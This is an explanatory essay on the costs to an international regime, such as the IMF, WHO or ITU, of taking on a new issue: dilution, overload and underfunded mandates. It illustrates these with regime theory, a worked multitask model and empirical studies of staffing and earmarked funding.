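# Costs to an International Regime of Taking On a New Issue

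## Host regimes, new issues and what counts as a cost

States often give a new international problem to a treaty body or organization they set up for a different one. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, now also covers gases that mainly harm the climate. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telephone, radio and data networks, has taken up artificial intelligence. Here, the existing body is called the host and the new problem the guest issue. The host's core mission is the work its founders wrote into its treaty. This section is about the possible harm to the host, which can become worse at its core mission even when the move serves the guest issue well.

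### Regimes, organizations and who decides

A regime is the set of rules, treaties and organizations through which states manage one problem together. The usual starting point is the definition in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982): "principles, norms, rules, and decisionmaking procedures around which actor expectations converge" in a given area. The convergence of expectations matters because a regime has force only so far as governments expect one another to follow it.

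Young (2012), in *Regime Theory Thirty Years On*, distinguishes organizations, which have offices, personnel, budgets and legal personality (the standing in law to own property or sign a contract), from regimes, which consist of rights, rules and procedures. Some regimes have their own organization, as the trade regime has the World Trade Organization (WTO). Others rely on an existing one, as the ozone regime does on the United Nations Environment Programme. A guest issue can therefore damage an organization by using up its money or staff, and a regime by leading governments to stop following its rules.

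Member states have the final say. They meet as an assembly or, under many treaties, as a conference of the parties. Larger organizations often add a governing council, a smaller group of members that meets more often and steers the work between full assemblies. The secretariat, the permanent staff, prepares meetings and carries out decisions, and many treaties also have a scientific body to advise the members. Secretariats and scientific bodies have some influence too, and *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* (Adipudi and Kim, 2024) describes them as operating autonomously. A mandate is a task that member states have formally given the organization.

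Harm to a host regime matters only if the regime was achieving something, and some scholars doubt that regimes achieve anything. Susan Strange and John Mearsheimer, two critics whom Young answers, hold that institutions merely reflect the balance of power among states. Young reviews three decades of research and concludes that regimes make a considerable difference under a range of conditions but never account for the whole outcome.

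### Why states use a body that already exists

The simplest reason to add a new issue to an existing regime is that doing so is quicker and costs less than creating a new body. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), explains this through transaction costs, meaning the effort of gathering governments, informing them and striking a bargain. An existing regime already has a place to meet, a secretariat that can help broker agreement, and general rules that nobody needs to renegotiate. His earlier article, *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), states that a regime is worth building for *n* agreements when *F* + *nr* is less than *na*, where *F* is the cost of setting up the framework, *r* the cost of each agreement inside it and *a* the cost of each agreement made without it. When a new issue joins an existing regime, the members have already incurred *F*, so the issue costs them only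 *r*, whereas a new body would cost *F* as well.

Keohane suggests that, "up to a point", each additional issue may cost a regime less than the one before, which economists call increasing returns to scale. In a footnote to the 1982 article, he concedes that many interlinked issues can also make a regime harder to supply, citing the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s. His argument covers the cost of handling the new issue but does not address how that issue affects the cost of handling existing ones.

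Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, add a reason that has less to do with efficiency. In their account, governments start from what exists and stop at the first option that is good enough, rather than comparing every possible arrangement. They consider using the obvious existing body first, then choosing among several, then changing the rules of one, and finally creating a new one. When the SARS virus appeared, the World Health Organization was the obvious place to take it. A North American trade dispute might go either to the WTO or to the regional trade agreement. Governments rarely create new bodies, and tend to do so after a breakdown or major crisis, as they did after the Second World War. If this account is right, the choice of a host is weak evidence that the host suits the task, and governments that stop searching early are unlikely to have worked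 out the long-run effects on the host.

Governments may also bring an issue into a regime because the two already conflict. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, distinguish positive spillovers, where cooperation on one issue helps cooperation on another, from negative spillovers, where it hinders it. They argue, and test on environmental regimes, that only negative spillovers lead states to integrate regimes, which states do to limit the damage. The conventional view was that both kinds lead to integration. An issue brought in for this reason was already hindering the host regime from outside, which makes its cost harder to measure later.

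### How a guest issue arrives

The most formal way for a regime to take on a new issue is to amend its treaty, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did in 2016 when they adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons. An amendment changes the founding rules and generally binds only the states that ratify it, so each government must decide whether to accept the new task.

Passing a resolution is a lighter step than changing the treaty. The members, meeting as an assembly or conference, instruct the organization to work on an issue and leave the treaty as it stands, as ITU members have done for artificial intelligence. Jupille and colleagues would class most such decisions as ordinary use of an institution, and reserve the word "change" for revisions of higher-order rules such as a founding treaty. That label can mislead about size, because a resolution can add a great deal of work without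 changing the treaty.

The third route begins with the secretariat. In *Displacement, Development, and Climate Change*, Hall (2016) studied how the United Nations refugee agency, the International Organization for Migration and the United Nations Development Programme took up climate change, which was in none of their original mandates. She argues that officials often decided whether and how to expand into the new area, then lobbied states to endorse the move. In *Combating Ineffectiveness*, Conliffe (2011) found a similar pattern at the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, where the secretariat led a drive to link the treaty to climate change. Jinnah (2011) calls the wider practice "climate change bandwagoning".

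The routes can overlap, because staff may work on an issue for years before the regime receives a formal mandate for it. The date of the resolution may therefore be a poor guide to when the new issue began to take up the host regime's time.

### Costs to the host and risks to the guest issue

Taking on a new issue has a cost for the host regime when the host's own work deteriorates. This is easily confused with the host handling the new issue badly because it lacks the right expertise, powers or members. If a fisheries commission takes on seabed mining, for example, it may write weak mining rules while its catch limits hold up as before, or it may write excellent mining rules while nobody updates the catch limits. Only the second outcome is a cost to the host. Poor handling of the new issue becomes a cost if it harms the core mission, for instance because governments lose confidence in the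 commission as a whole.

Four costs recur when a regime takes on a new issue. Dilution occurs when staff and members turn to the new issue and give less effort or attention to the core mission. Overload occurs when the host has more tasks than its money, staff and knowledge can support. Politicization occurs when wider political conflict enters work that members had treated as technical. Withdrawal occurs when a member formally leaves, though members can also withdraw partially by not paying dues, refusing to sign agreements or blocking decisions.

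One cost can lead to another. If a rich member leaves over a politicized issue, the regime loses that member's dues and has to do the same tasks with a smaller budget. Adipudi and Kim score environmental treaties partly by the combined economic output of their members. They give the Convention on Biological Diversity 0.714 out of 1 for membership because the United States is not a party. The weighting is their assumption, but the score gives an idea of how much one absence can matter.

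### Three tests for a claim of harm

Anyone claiming that a guest issue harmed its host regime has to show that the regime's core work got worse, trace the change to the guest issue, and work out what would have happened without it.

The tests adapt a method for measuring how much good a regime does. Helm and Sprinz (1999) placed actual policy on a scale from what would happen with no regime to what would happen with a perfect one. If states cut a pollutant by 30%, but would have cut it by 10% with no regime and by 60% with a perfect one, the regime's score is (30 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 0.4. A new issue harms its host regime when the regime's score would have been higher without it.

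The first test requires a choice of what to measure. Helm and Sprinz considered the state of the environment, which may respond only after many years, and the rules a regime produces, which governments may ignore. They chose an intermediate measure, cuts in emissions, because these follow fairly directly from the rules and have reliable data. The equivalent for a host might be inspections carried out, national reports reviewed or harmful substances taken off the market. Helm and Sprinz also warn against using a treaty's own targets as the standard, since the members set them and a modest target is easy to meet. If a host's members set lower targets after a guest issue arrives, the host will still meet them and appear unharmed.

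The second test is about cause. Helm and Sprinz point out that sulphur dioxide emissions in Eastern Europe fell significantly in the decade after states concluded the 1985 Helsinki Sulphur Protocol, but the collapse of the region's economies in that decade could explain virtually all of the fall. Similarly, a host may decline after taking on a guest issue because of a recession, a war or a budget cut that was coming anyway. To pass the test, a claim needs a chain of events in the right order, for example that staff moved from one task to the other and the deadlines they used to meet then slipped. Scholars call this process tracing. Its weakness, as Helm and Sprinz note, is that it depends heavily on the researcher's judgement.

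The third test will be hard for most claims to meet, because nobody can observe the world without the guest issue. Thomas Bernauer, whom Helm and Sprinz quote, complained that such comparisons bring in "more or less informed speculation". Helm and Sprinz side with another political scientist, James Fearon, who held that testing a causal claim without an experiment requires imagining the alternative, and that researchers should do so openly and carefully. They interviewed experienced policy experts from different groups and averaged the answers. Averaging reduces the effect of any one person's bias, but not of errors that all the experts share.

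The cost to a host regime also depends on what would have happened without the guest issue. States might have left the problem alone, or they might have built a new body, which could have competed with the host for the same money and diplomats. If Johnson and Urpelainen are right about negative spillovers, the problem might have gone on undermining the host from outside. A cost that looks large compared with the first alternative can shrink or disappear compared with the others.

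Predictions of harm cannot yet pass any of these tests, because the events have not happened. They can still be reasonable, but their support has to come from the experience of hosts that faced something similar and from the plausibility of each step in the predicted chain of events.

### Net cost

Guest issues can also bring a host money, members, data and public attention. Net cost is the harm to the host's core mission minus these benefits, both measured against what would have happened without the guest issue.

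Suppose a treaty on the safe storage of toxic chemicals has a secretariat that inspects 100 sites a year. The members ask it to track plastic waste in rivers as well, and five years later it inspects only 80. Ten of the 20 lost inspections would have been lost anyway, because two large members had decided to cut their contributions before anyone raised the subject of plastics. The plastics work takes staff time worth 16 inspections, but it also attracts a donor who pays for satellite images, which help the inspectors plan their visits and fit in 6 more. The net cost of taking on plastics is therefore 16 minus 6, or 10 inspections a year.

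The second column below changes one figure. The images are now good enough to allow 20 extra inspections.

| Inspections a year | Modest benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the guest issue | 100 | 100 |
| Five years later, without the guest issue | 90 | 90 |
| Lost to staff time on plastics | 16 | 16 |
| Gained from satellite images | 6 | 20 |
| Five years later, actual | 80 | 94 |
| Net cost | 10 | −4 |

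In the second version, inspections still fall from 100 to 94, and a critic could point to the decline, but the host has 4 more inspections a year than it otherwise would have. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by comparing 90 with 80 and then subtracting the 6 inspections gained from the difference. This counts the benefit twice, because the actual figure of 80 already includes those 6 inspections.

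The benefits of taking on a new issue can rarely be measured in the same unit as the harm. Conliffe judges that the desertification convention was largely ineffective before its secretariat turned to climate change, and for such a body the prospect of renewed relevance may outweigh a good deal of lost effort. She proposes three criteria for predicting whether a link to another regime will help the regime that seeks it: whether the link contributes to that regime's own goals, whether the knowledge it offers is credible, and whether the link is politically feasible for the other regime. She concludes that secretariats can harm the regimes they serve as well as help them.

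Net cost measures the effect on the host alone. Adipudi and Kim use a broader idea, net effectiveness, which adds up the performance of all the institutions that affect one another. A new issue can therefore be a net cost to the host and still raise net effectiveness. If the plastics programme cleans up a hundred rivers but leads to 10 fewer chemical inspections a year, governments may reasonably think the trade-off worthwhile, even though the chemicals treaty has borne a cost.

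## How added tasks draw effort away from the core mission

An organization can drift from its core mission without anyone deciding to neglect it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in a 1991 article about workers who have several tasks. Suppose an employer wants two things from a worker but can see the results of one much better than the other. If the employer pays for the visible results, the worker spends more time on them and less on the other task. In their best-known example, a school that pays teachers by test scores gets less work on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both tasks may do better to pay a flat wage.

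International organizations seldom pay their staff by results. Members instead reward staff with larger budgets, attention from ministers and the chance to work on something that matters. A new issue often brings more of these rewards than an old one. A climate programme can attract headlines in its first year, whereas a good inspection system mostly prevents accidents, which attracts little attention.

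### A worked example

Take a host with *T* = 100 units of staff effort. It puts *x* units into the core mission and the remaining *T* − *x* into the guest issue. The output of each task is the square root of the effort behind it, so each extra unit adds a little less than the one before. Members reward core results with weight *a* and guest results with weight *b*, and staff choose *x* to make

2*a*√*x* + 2*b*√(*T* − *x*)

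as large as possible. At the best split, staff gain nothing by moving one more unit from one task to the other, which means that *a*/√*x* = *b*/√(*T* − *x*). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the core's share of effort:

*x*/*T* = *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²)

With *a* = 1, the core gets all 100 units of effort before the regime takes on the guest issue (*b* = 0), and its output is 10. If members then reward guest results half as strongly as core results (*b* = 0.5), the core keeps 80% of the effort and its output falls to 8.94, a loss of about 11%. If they reward both equally (*b* = 1), the core keeps 50% and its output falls to 7.07, a loss of about 29%.

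Core output falls by less than core effort because staff drop their least productive core work first. The split of effort is sensitive to the rewards, which are squared in the formula. When *b* doubles from 0.5 to 1, effort on the guest issue rises from a quarter of that on the core to an equal amount.

The total of 100 units is an assumption. A guest issue that brings its own staff raises *T*, but to keep 100 units on the core mission, the host would need a total of 125 units when *b* = 0.5 and 200 when *b* = 1.

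### When guest work helps the core

So far the example assumes that guest work contributes nothing to the core mission, which is often wrong. Suppose instead that each unit of guest effort has a spillover equal to *s* units of core effort. The core then receives the equivalent of *x* + *s*(*T* − *x*) units of effort. With *b* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, that is 80 + 10 = 90 units, and core output falls by 5% instead of 11%.

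| Spillover *s* | Core output if the core keeps 80% of effort | Core output if the core keeps 50% of effort |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −16% | −50% |
| 0 | −11% | −29% |
| 0.5 | −5% | −13% |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +5% | +12% |

The loss disappears when *s* reaches 1, no matter how staff divide their time. This requires an hour on the guest issue to help the core mission as much as an hour on the core mission itself, so it is not enough for the two subjects to be related.

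The table holds the split of effort fixed. The result is worse if staff account for the spillover when they divide their time, that is, if they put *x* + *s*(*T* − *x*) in place of *x* in the first square root. Each unit of guest work then takes less away from the core, so they do more of it. With *b* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, they move 67 units to the guest issue rather than 20, and core output falls by 18%, more than with no spillover at all. The loss still vanishes at *s* = 1, but below that point a genuine link between two issues can increase the loss to the core.

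Johnson and Urpelainen use "spillover" more broadly, for effects between issues whichever body handles them, but their finding still suggests what value *s* is likely to take. If states merge issues only when the spillovers are negative, hosts will tend to receive guest issues from the top of the table. Taking on such an issue should be compared with leaving it with another body. Suppose that body puts 50 units of effort into the issue, and each unit undoes half a unit of the host's work. The host's 100 units then achieve only 75 units of work. If the host instead takes over the issue and stops the damage by spending 20 of its own units, it has 80 left for the core mission, which gets less staff time but better results.

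### Who pushes an organization into new work

The model takes the rewards as given and doesn't explain who brings in the guest issue. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), point to the staff. They argue that officials have power of their own, whereas most theories of the time treated international organizations as machinery that states operate. This power exists because others accept the officials' rules and expertise as authoritative and because officials define the problem. That definition tends to widen. An organization that trains police in a country emerging from dictatorship finds that police need courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, and each of these reasonable steps adds a task.

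They call behaviour dysfunctional when it undermines the organization's own stated goals, and they leave it to research to find out when an organization's culture has that effect. They do not claim that widening always harms an organization. One route they describe is specialization, in which experts in a separate unit develop their own worldview and commitments, which can diverge from those of the rest of the organization. A new unit for a guest issue is a likely place for this to happen.

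The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet has studied such a case at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's founders gave it no role in medical ethics, but its officials created one in the 1990s. They relied heavily on a committee of outside experts, the International Bioethics Committee, which gave the subject standing before governments negotiated over it. UNESCO's members adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997 and a general declaration on bioethics in 2005. In Littoz-Monnet's account, the officials used expert knowledge to expand their field of work.

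Officials do not always want to expand, however. *Moving beyond Mandates* (2024), a chapter on the UN Development Programme (UNDP) that draws on more than fifty interviews, supports Hall's view that the heads of an organization decide whether to take up a new area. William Draper, who led UNDP until 1993, saw the environment as future business. UNDP gained early access to the Global Environment Facility, a new fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, and received more than $150 million from it between 1994 and 1997. That money dominated the work of UNDP's environment division, but the division had little influence over UNDP's other programmes. A new issue with its own money and its own unit may therefore leave the rest of an organization largely undisturbed, though it will not help the rest much either. UNDP is also a poor test of whether new tasks dilute an organization's core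 mission, because by the early 1990s it already worked on almost everything and had no clear core.

Liu, in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026), combines the two views. Staff take the initiative, but they move toward whatever the organization's most powerful member cares about, because their budgets, careers and chances of doing important work depend on that member's support. In the model's terms, the leading member sets *b*. Liu interviewed 14 people with experience of 11 organizations. A former senior official of the Caribbean Development Bank recalled that many members and staff wanted more projects with private companies, but Canada was not interested and the idea made little progress. The bank did more and more work on gender, which Canada cared about.

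### Evidence from job advertisements and research papers

Liu tests the argument on 630,500 job advertisements that 234 organizations published between 2007 and 2024. Each advertisement lists the tasks a new employee will do. Officials write the advertisements for applicants rather than governments, so they have little reason to embellish them. Liu coded 3,106 advertisements by hand and used them to train a language model, which sorted the rest into 27 subjects. If a job covers three subjects, each counts for a third. The average of these shares across an organization's advertisements shows how it divides the work of its new staff.

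The test compares organizations before and after an issue suddenly became prominent. The dividing line is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for artificial intelligence and the negotiation of the Paris Agreement in 2015 for climate change. Liu treats the member with the largest economy as each organization's leading member, and judges its interest mainly by whether it mentioned the issue more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly. Bodies with distant mandates, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources, serve as a comparison group for what would have happened anyway.

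Where the leading member had become more interested in AI, the share of new jobs' content devoted to telecommunications and AI rose by about 23.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Climate work also rose, by an estimated 121 extra hires per organization across 43 organizations. Where the leading member showed no new interest, Liu found no significant change for either issue. In the year after Donald Trump won the November 2016 US presidential election, development organizations in which the United States was the largest economy cut climate's share of new jobs' content by about 26 points. Across all US-led organizations, the share fell by 8.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

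These figures show where new staff time went, but they are shares of a total, so a rise in one subject lowers the others even if the organization is growing and has cut no existing work. Liu replies that staff numbers in UN bodies grow by only about 3% a year, far too slowly to account for the change, so some of the new work must have replaced old work. One person with experience of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, complained that new climate economists were filling the hiring pipeline and that "we are no longer hiring traditional macroeconomists."

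The AI result needs more caution than the climate one. Liu measured AI together with telecommunications because few advertisements concerned AI itself, which made up well under 1% of the content of jobs across all organizations. Much of the 23.7-point rise must therefore be wider digital work. More generally, job advertisements show what an organization intends its new staff to do, not whether its inspections, loans or reviews got worse. Liu's data therefore support only one step in the argument for harm, the movement of staff.

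Liu also found that, across 90 organizations, a rise in earmarked climate funding did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later. Staff seem to have acted before donors did, although this test cannot detect private pressure from governments.

*Global Governance Unbound* (2024) examines all 3,571 papers that IMF researchers published between 2004 and 2018, using software that groups pages by similar wording so that nobody has to choose the topics in advance. The number of topics per year fluctuated until 2015 and then climbed steadily. Papers on climate change were rare before 2015 and papers on gender before 2016, after which both became more common. Before 2015 the word "climate" mostly appeared near words such as "business" and "investment", but afterwards it appeared near "mitigation", "adaptation" and "disasters".

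The introduction to *Global Governance Unbound* states that the core topics lost out, but the evidence is weaker than that claim. The number of paragraphs the Fund's researchers published each year stayed roughly constant while the number of topics grew, which leaves less room for each topic. The study's conclusion calls this "suggestive". The new topics' shares were also small, with no single climate topic taking up more than about 1% of the material in any year and no gender topic more than about 3%. Researchers also have more freedom over their papers than over the Fund's loans, so new interests should appear first and most strongly in the papers.

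The study also examines lending, using data on 106 countries from 2000 to 2019. Countries where gender inequality had worsened were more likely to receive an IMF loan before 2015 but less likely afterward. Countries with rising damage from climate disasters became more likely to receive one. The authors read both results as a sign that the new concerns had reached the Fund's main business. The gender result fits that reading fairly well, but the disaster result is ambiguous, because a hurricane that destroys a country's exports and forces it to import food and building materials creates the kind of payments crisis the IMF was founded to handle.

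The two studies disagree about whether dilution lasts. *Global Governance Unbound* argues that expansion is hard to undo because the staff who gain expertise in the new area and the countries that benefit from it will defend it. Liu finds that US-led development organizations cut back within a year of a change in American priorities. Both may be right. Many international officials work on short contracts, so managers can change the mix of new posts quickly while existing staff and programmes remain. The core mission could then recover its share of new hires well before its share of all staff and programmes.

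### Mission creep at the World Bank and the IMF

This kind of expansion is usually called mission creep. Some scholars use the term neutrally for any new area of work, but in politics it is an accusation. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, accused the Bank of it in "The World Bank's Mission Creep", a 2001 article in *Foreign Affairs*. The Bank had started by lending for reconstruction and large public works and had since moved into health, the environment, governance and much else. Einhorn argued that its mission had become too complex for anyone to manage. She thought calls for more focus achieved little because every task had a constituency ready to defend it.

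On 23 April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar charge against the IMF in a speech to the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial firms. He warned that work on climate, gender and social policy was crowding out the Fund's core economic tasks. Liu quotes him as saying, "We must make the IMF the IMF again." Bessent served a president hostile to climate policy, but a similar complaint had come from the Biden administration, which supported climate cooperation. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a Treasury official, urged the IMF to focus on economic issues and said it should not be the expert on climate.

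Shambaugh's remark fits poorly with Liu's theory. If staff follow the leading member's priorities, the United States should have been content with the Fund's climate work while Biden was president. Liu answers that staff may pursue a priority further than the member wants, because they seek attention and resources while the member wants a sensible division of labour among organizations. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since it can explain both a member's approval and its irritation.

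Defenders of the Fund's wider work mostly argue that the new issues are relevant to its mandate. The IMF calls an issue "macro-critical" if it affects the stability of a whole economy, as climate change and the exclusion of women from work both can. A former senior leader told Liu that the mandate had stayed the same and only its application had changed. The relevance argument implies that *s* is above zero, which is probably true. By the arithmetic above, however, *s* must be at least 1 for the new work to take nothing away from the core mission. An Australian Treasury paper said that "the challenge is knowing when to stop," because nearly every part of an economy matters to the whole.

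A better defence, at least for some years, is that the Fund's staff had time to spare. Demand for its loans fell in the 2000s, and by December 2007 it was planning job cuts. If staff would otherwise have had little to do, moving them to new subjects took little effort away from the core mission and may have kept skilled people in place for the next crisis. This defence is weaker once crises return and the same staff have to do both jobs.

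Members are also partly responsible. *Global Governance Unbound* notes that the United States pressed the World Bank to do more about the environment in the early 2000s, and that many states still want the financial institutions to work on climate. Expansion may also replace older policies that were not working well. These are reasons to think expansion is worthwhile overall, but they do not show that the original work was unharmed.

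Neither Einhorn nor Bessent measured that harm, for example by checking whether warnings of financial crises came later or rescue loans had worse terms. The evidence from the IMF supports only the claim that attention shifted after 2015, by a modest amount in research, and that some of it probably came from core subjects. Governments make similar arguments elsewhere, including at the ITU about artificial intelligence.

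### Whether breadth explains poor performance

If added tasks seriously weaken organizations, broad ones should perform worse than narrow ones. The closest thing to a test is Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), which compares 53 organizations using ratings from the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. The ratings cover whether each organization achieves its objectives, spends money well and responds to the people and groups it deals with. Lall's own question was whether poor performance comes from staff who pursue their own ends, as critics of "runaway" bureaucracies believe, or from states that interfere.

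Lall blames states when international organizations perform poorly. Governments have reason to agree on common goals before they create an organization, but once it exists, circumstances change and each government is tempted to bend it toward its own interests. Organizations should therefore do better when their staff have real independence. Lall surveyed the organizations about who actually proposes policies, drafts the budget and sets the agenda, and how governing bodies reach decisions. He used their financial statements to work out how much of their money comes from sources other than governments. Organizations with more independence in practice had better ratings, and the link was statistically strong in five of his six main comparisons. Independence on paper, in treaties and rules of procedure, made no clear difference. In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) repeats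 the exercise for 54 institutions over several years. The average correlation with performance is 0.54 for practical independence and close to zero for formal independence.

Good performance may also earn an organization more independence, as Lall acknowledges, so the link probably runs in both directions. For the question of dilution, the greater limit is that his models don't account for how many different tasks an organization has. His main models control for its staff numbers, its age and whether it has offices abroad, and further checks add its field of work and the power and diversity of its members. His results therefore neither support nor refute the idea that breadth harms performance.

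Lall's paired case study has the same gap. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) both work on hunger, and they have nearly the same members and about 4,000 full-time staff each. Among 50 rated organizations, the WFP had the eighth-highest average score and the FAO the fifth-lowest. Lall attributes the difference to government interference, because committees of government delegates write the FAO's main plans while WFP officials write their own. But the FAO also has a wider range of tasks, which could explain the difference too. It collects statistics, gives policy advice, writes codes of conduct and runs field projects, while the WFP mainly delivers food.

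Liu's data show that the World Bank spreads its staff over many subjects, yet Lall counts it among the strong performers. One case is limited evidence, but it counts against any simple rule that broad organizations perform badly. The ratings measure an organization against its stated objectives, which include a guest issue once members add it. Good work on the guest issue can therefore hide decline in the core mission. A fairer test would combine Liu's measure of how widely each organization spreads its staff with ratings of performance on the original mission alone.

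### Moving the guest issue out

In their article, Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so that rewards for the first do not pull effort from the second. For an international regime, this means moving the guest issue into a separate body. The host can then put all its effort into its core mission again, but it loses any spillover, and the members have to set up a new framework, which they had avoided by using an existing one.

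Responsibility for AIDS moved in this way from the World Health Organization (WHO) to a joint UN programme. The WHO set up a special programme on AIDS in 1987, and it soon became one of the organization's largest. Other UN agencies started their own AIDS projects. By the early 1990s, donors were complaining of rivalry and duplication, and critics thought the WHO's approach was too medical for an epidemic that also involved schooling, poverty and discrimination. In 1994 the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed the joint programme, UNAIDS, which began work in January 1996 with six sponsors, including the WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank.

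Governments moved the AIDS programme from the WHO to UNAIDS mainly to improve the response to AIDS, and it is hard to say how much the WHO's core mission gained. Donors had funded the programme largely through voluntary contributions, which could leave with it, so the WHO stood to regain mainly its leaders' attention. The WHO also kept a role in AIDS as a sponsor of UNAIDS, and in 2003 the two bodies launched a campaign to get three million people onto treatment by 2005. Lall still lists the WHO among the institutions that have fallen short, citing its failure to build the programmes and monitoring systems needed against the deadliest infectious diseases. The WHO might have done worse had it kept the AIDS programme, but removing this one large added task was clearly not enough to make it strong.

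A separate body is also easier to close than a department within a powerful organization. In September 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and moving its work into the rest of the UN system, which would again make AIDS an added issue for organizations with other core missions.

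## How new tasks outrun money and expertise

An organization can become overloaded even when its staff want to protect the core mission. Members usually decide its tasks in one meeting and its budget in another, and nothing forces the two decisions to match. The organization therefore often takes on new issues without the money or specialists they require.

### From resolution to unfunded task

International organizations have two main sources of money. Assessed contributions, the dues that members must pay, fund the regular budget. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations and companies that choose to give. Voluntary contributions that donors tie to a stated purpose are called earmarked funding.

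Members give the secretariat a new task by adopting a resolution, but a different committee sets the budget. The delegates who negotiate the resolution tend to come from the ministry that cares about the subject, and they want a strong text. On the budget committee, many governments insist on zero nominal growth, which holds the budget at the same figure while prices rise. The secretariat must then absorb the task, doing the work with the staff and money it already has. If it cannot, it looks for donors, who pay for the parts that interest them. After some years the programme may reflect the donors' priorities more than the resolution the members passed.

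Voting rules make it easy to adopt a new task. Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, but dues depend mainly on the size of a country's economy. The poorest members each pay 0.001% of the regular budget, while the United States is due to pay 22%. A small state that proposes a new programme gets the credit and pays almost none of the cost. Large contributors find it easier to refuse a bigger budget than to vote down a popular resolution.

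To help keep new tasks from outrunning money, the UN General Assembly's Rule 153 requires the Secretary-General to estimate a resolution's cost before members vote on it. In October 2025, UN budget officials briefed governments on how these estimates work (IISD, 2025). Members can weaken the rule by ordering the work "within existing resources". The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) found that more than 15% of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions ordered new activities on those terms, over four times the share in 2000. The phrase doesn't show how big each task is, and some are probably trivial, but the trend matters because the regular budget has hardly grown since 2020.

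### A flat budget over ten years

Suppose members hold a host's budget at 100 while its costs rise by 2% a year. After *n* years the budget is worth 100 / 1.02ⁿ at starting prices, or about 82 after ten years. If new tasks then take a tenth of the budget, about 74 is left for the core mission.

| Years | What the budget buys | Left for the core | Core's loss to rising costs | Core's loss to new tasks |
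|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6 | 81.5 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 82.0 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 60.6 | 32.7 | 6.7 |

Of the 26 units the core has lost after ten years, 18 would have been lost even without the new issue, so blaming that issue for the whole decline overstates its effect about threefold. To keep the core at its original level and still spend a tenth of the budget on new tasks, members would have to raise the budget to about 135 over the decade.

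The loss can also fall hardest on the work that members set up the host to do. Suppose 40 of the original 100 units go to things the host cannot easily cut, such as the annual assembly, translation, audits and the building. When the core's money falls from 100 to 74, the amount left for inspections, research and advice falls from 60 to 34. That is a loss of 43%, compared with 26% for the core as a whole.

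### What earmarked money protects and distorts

Voluntary contributions made up about 80% of the UN system's funds in 2023, according to the United Nations, and donors earmarked more than 85% of those contributions. Donors therefore fixed the purpose of at least two thirds of all the money.

Earmarked funding can protect the core mission. If a donor pays the whole cost of a new issue, the organization can hire separate staff for it and keep members' dues for the original work. UNDP's environment division, with its own money from the Global Environment Facility, came close to this. The ozone regime pays for projects in developing countries through a separate Multilateral Fund, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, pays for most of its nuclear security work with voluntary contributions.

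Donor funding keeps a new issue from drawing on the regular budget only if the donor pays the whole cost. Every project uses the host organization's accountants, lawyers, recruiters and offices, and hosts charge for these by adding a percentage to the direct cost. The UN Secretariat's standard rate is 13%, and several UN agencies charge around 8%. If a project has direct costs of $10 million and the host adds 13%, the host receives $1.3 million for support. If the support actually costs $2 million, the other $700,000 comes from the regular budget, which is meant for the core mission. The gap widens when donors bargain for a lower rate.

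Small grants stretch a regime's resources further because each one needs its own agreement, accounts and reports. More than 60% of government grants to the UN system in 2023 were below $1 million, and about three quarters of all grant transactions brought in only 16% of voluntary funds.

Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, proposed that this paperwork makes projects perform worse, so donors gain control over their money but get weaker results. Their evidence from World Bank projects supports the idea. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, studied whole organizations instead of single projects and also found that tightly earmarked money can hurt performance.

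Selection could bias this evidence in either direction. Donors might earmark money for unusually difficult projects, which would make earmarking look worse than it is. But *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations* (2024), which covers 2009 to 2020, found that organizations with better results attracted more earmarked money, so a simple comparison of organizations could understate the harm from earmarking. The same study found that better results did not bring more core funding. An organization that improves can therefore expect more earmarked money, which it cannot freely spend on its core mission.

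Earmarking may also draw organizations into new fields. The Center for Global Development (2025), a research institute, argues that donors in effect reward UN agencies for going beyond their mandates, and that this is one reason why food, refugee and migration agencies now compete. It also lists new crises and the agencies' wish to stay relevant as causes, and does not try to separate the effects of the three. Liu's data suggest that staff move before donors do, which is a reason for caution about the earmarking explanation.

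Over time, a regime's core mission can come to depend on money given for an added issue. Donations for eradicating polio have paid for much of the World Health Organization's disease surveillance in poorer countries, and the same staff also look out for measles and yellow fever. As polio money declines, the organization has to find other ways to pay for surveillance, which is part of its core mission.

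### The UN80 review of mandates

The largest recent attempt to measure this problem is part of the UN80 Initiative, a reform programme that António Guterres launched in March 2025, the UN's eightieth year. Its officials counted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements that the UN's main bodies had issued since 1946. They classed nearly 4,000 of these as active because UN offices cite them in the 2026 budget documents. Both figures count texts, and one text may contain a dozen tasks or none, so the number of separate tasks is still unknown.

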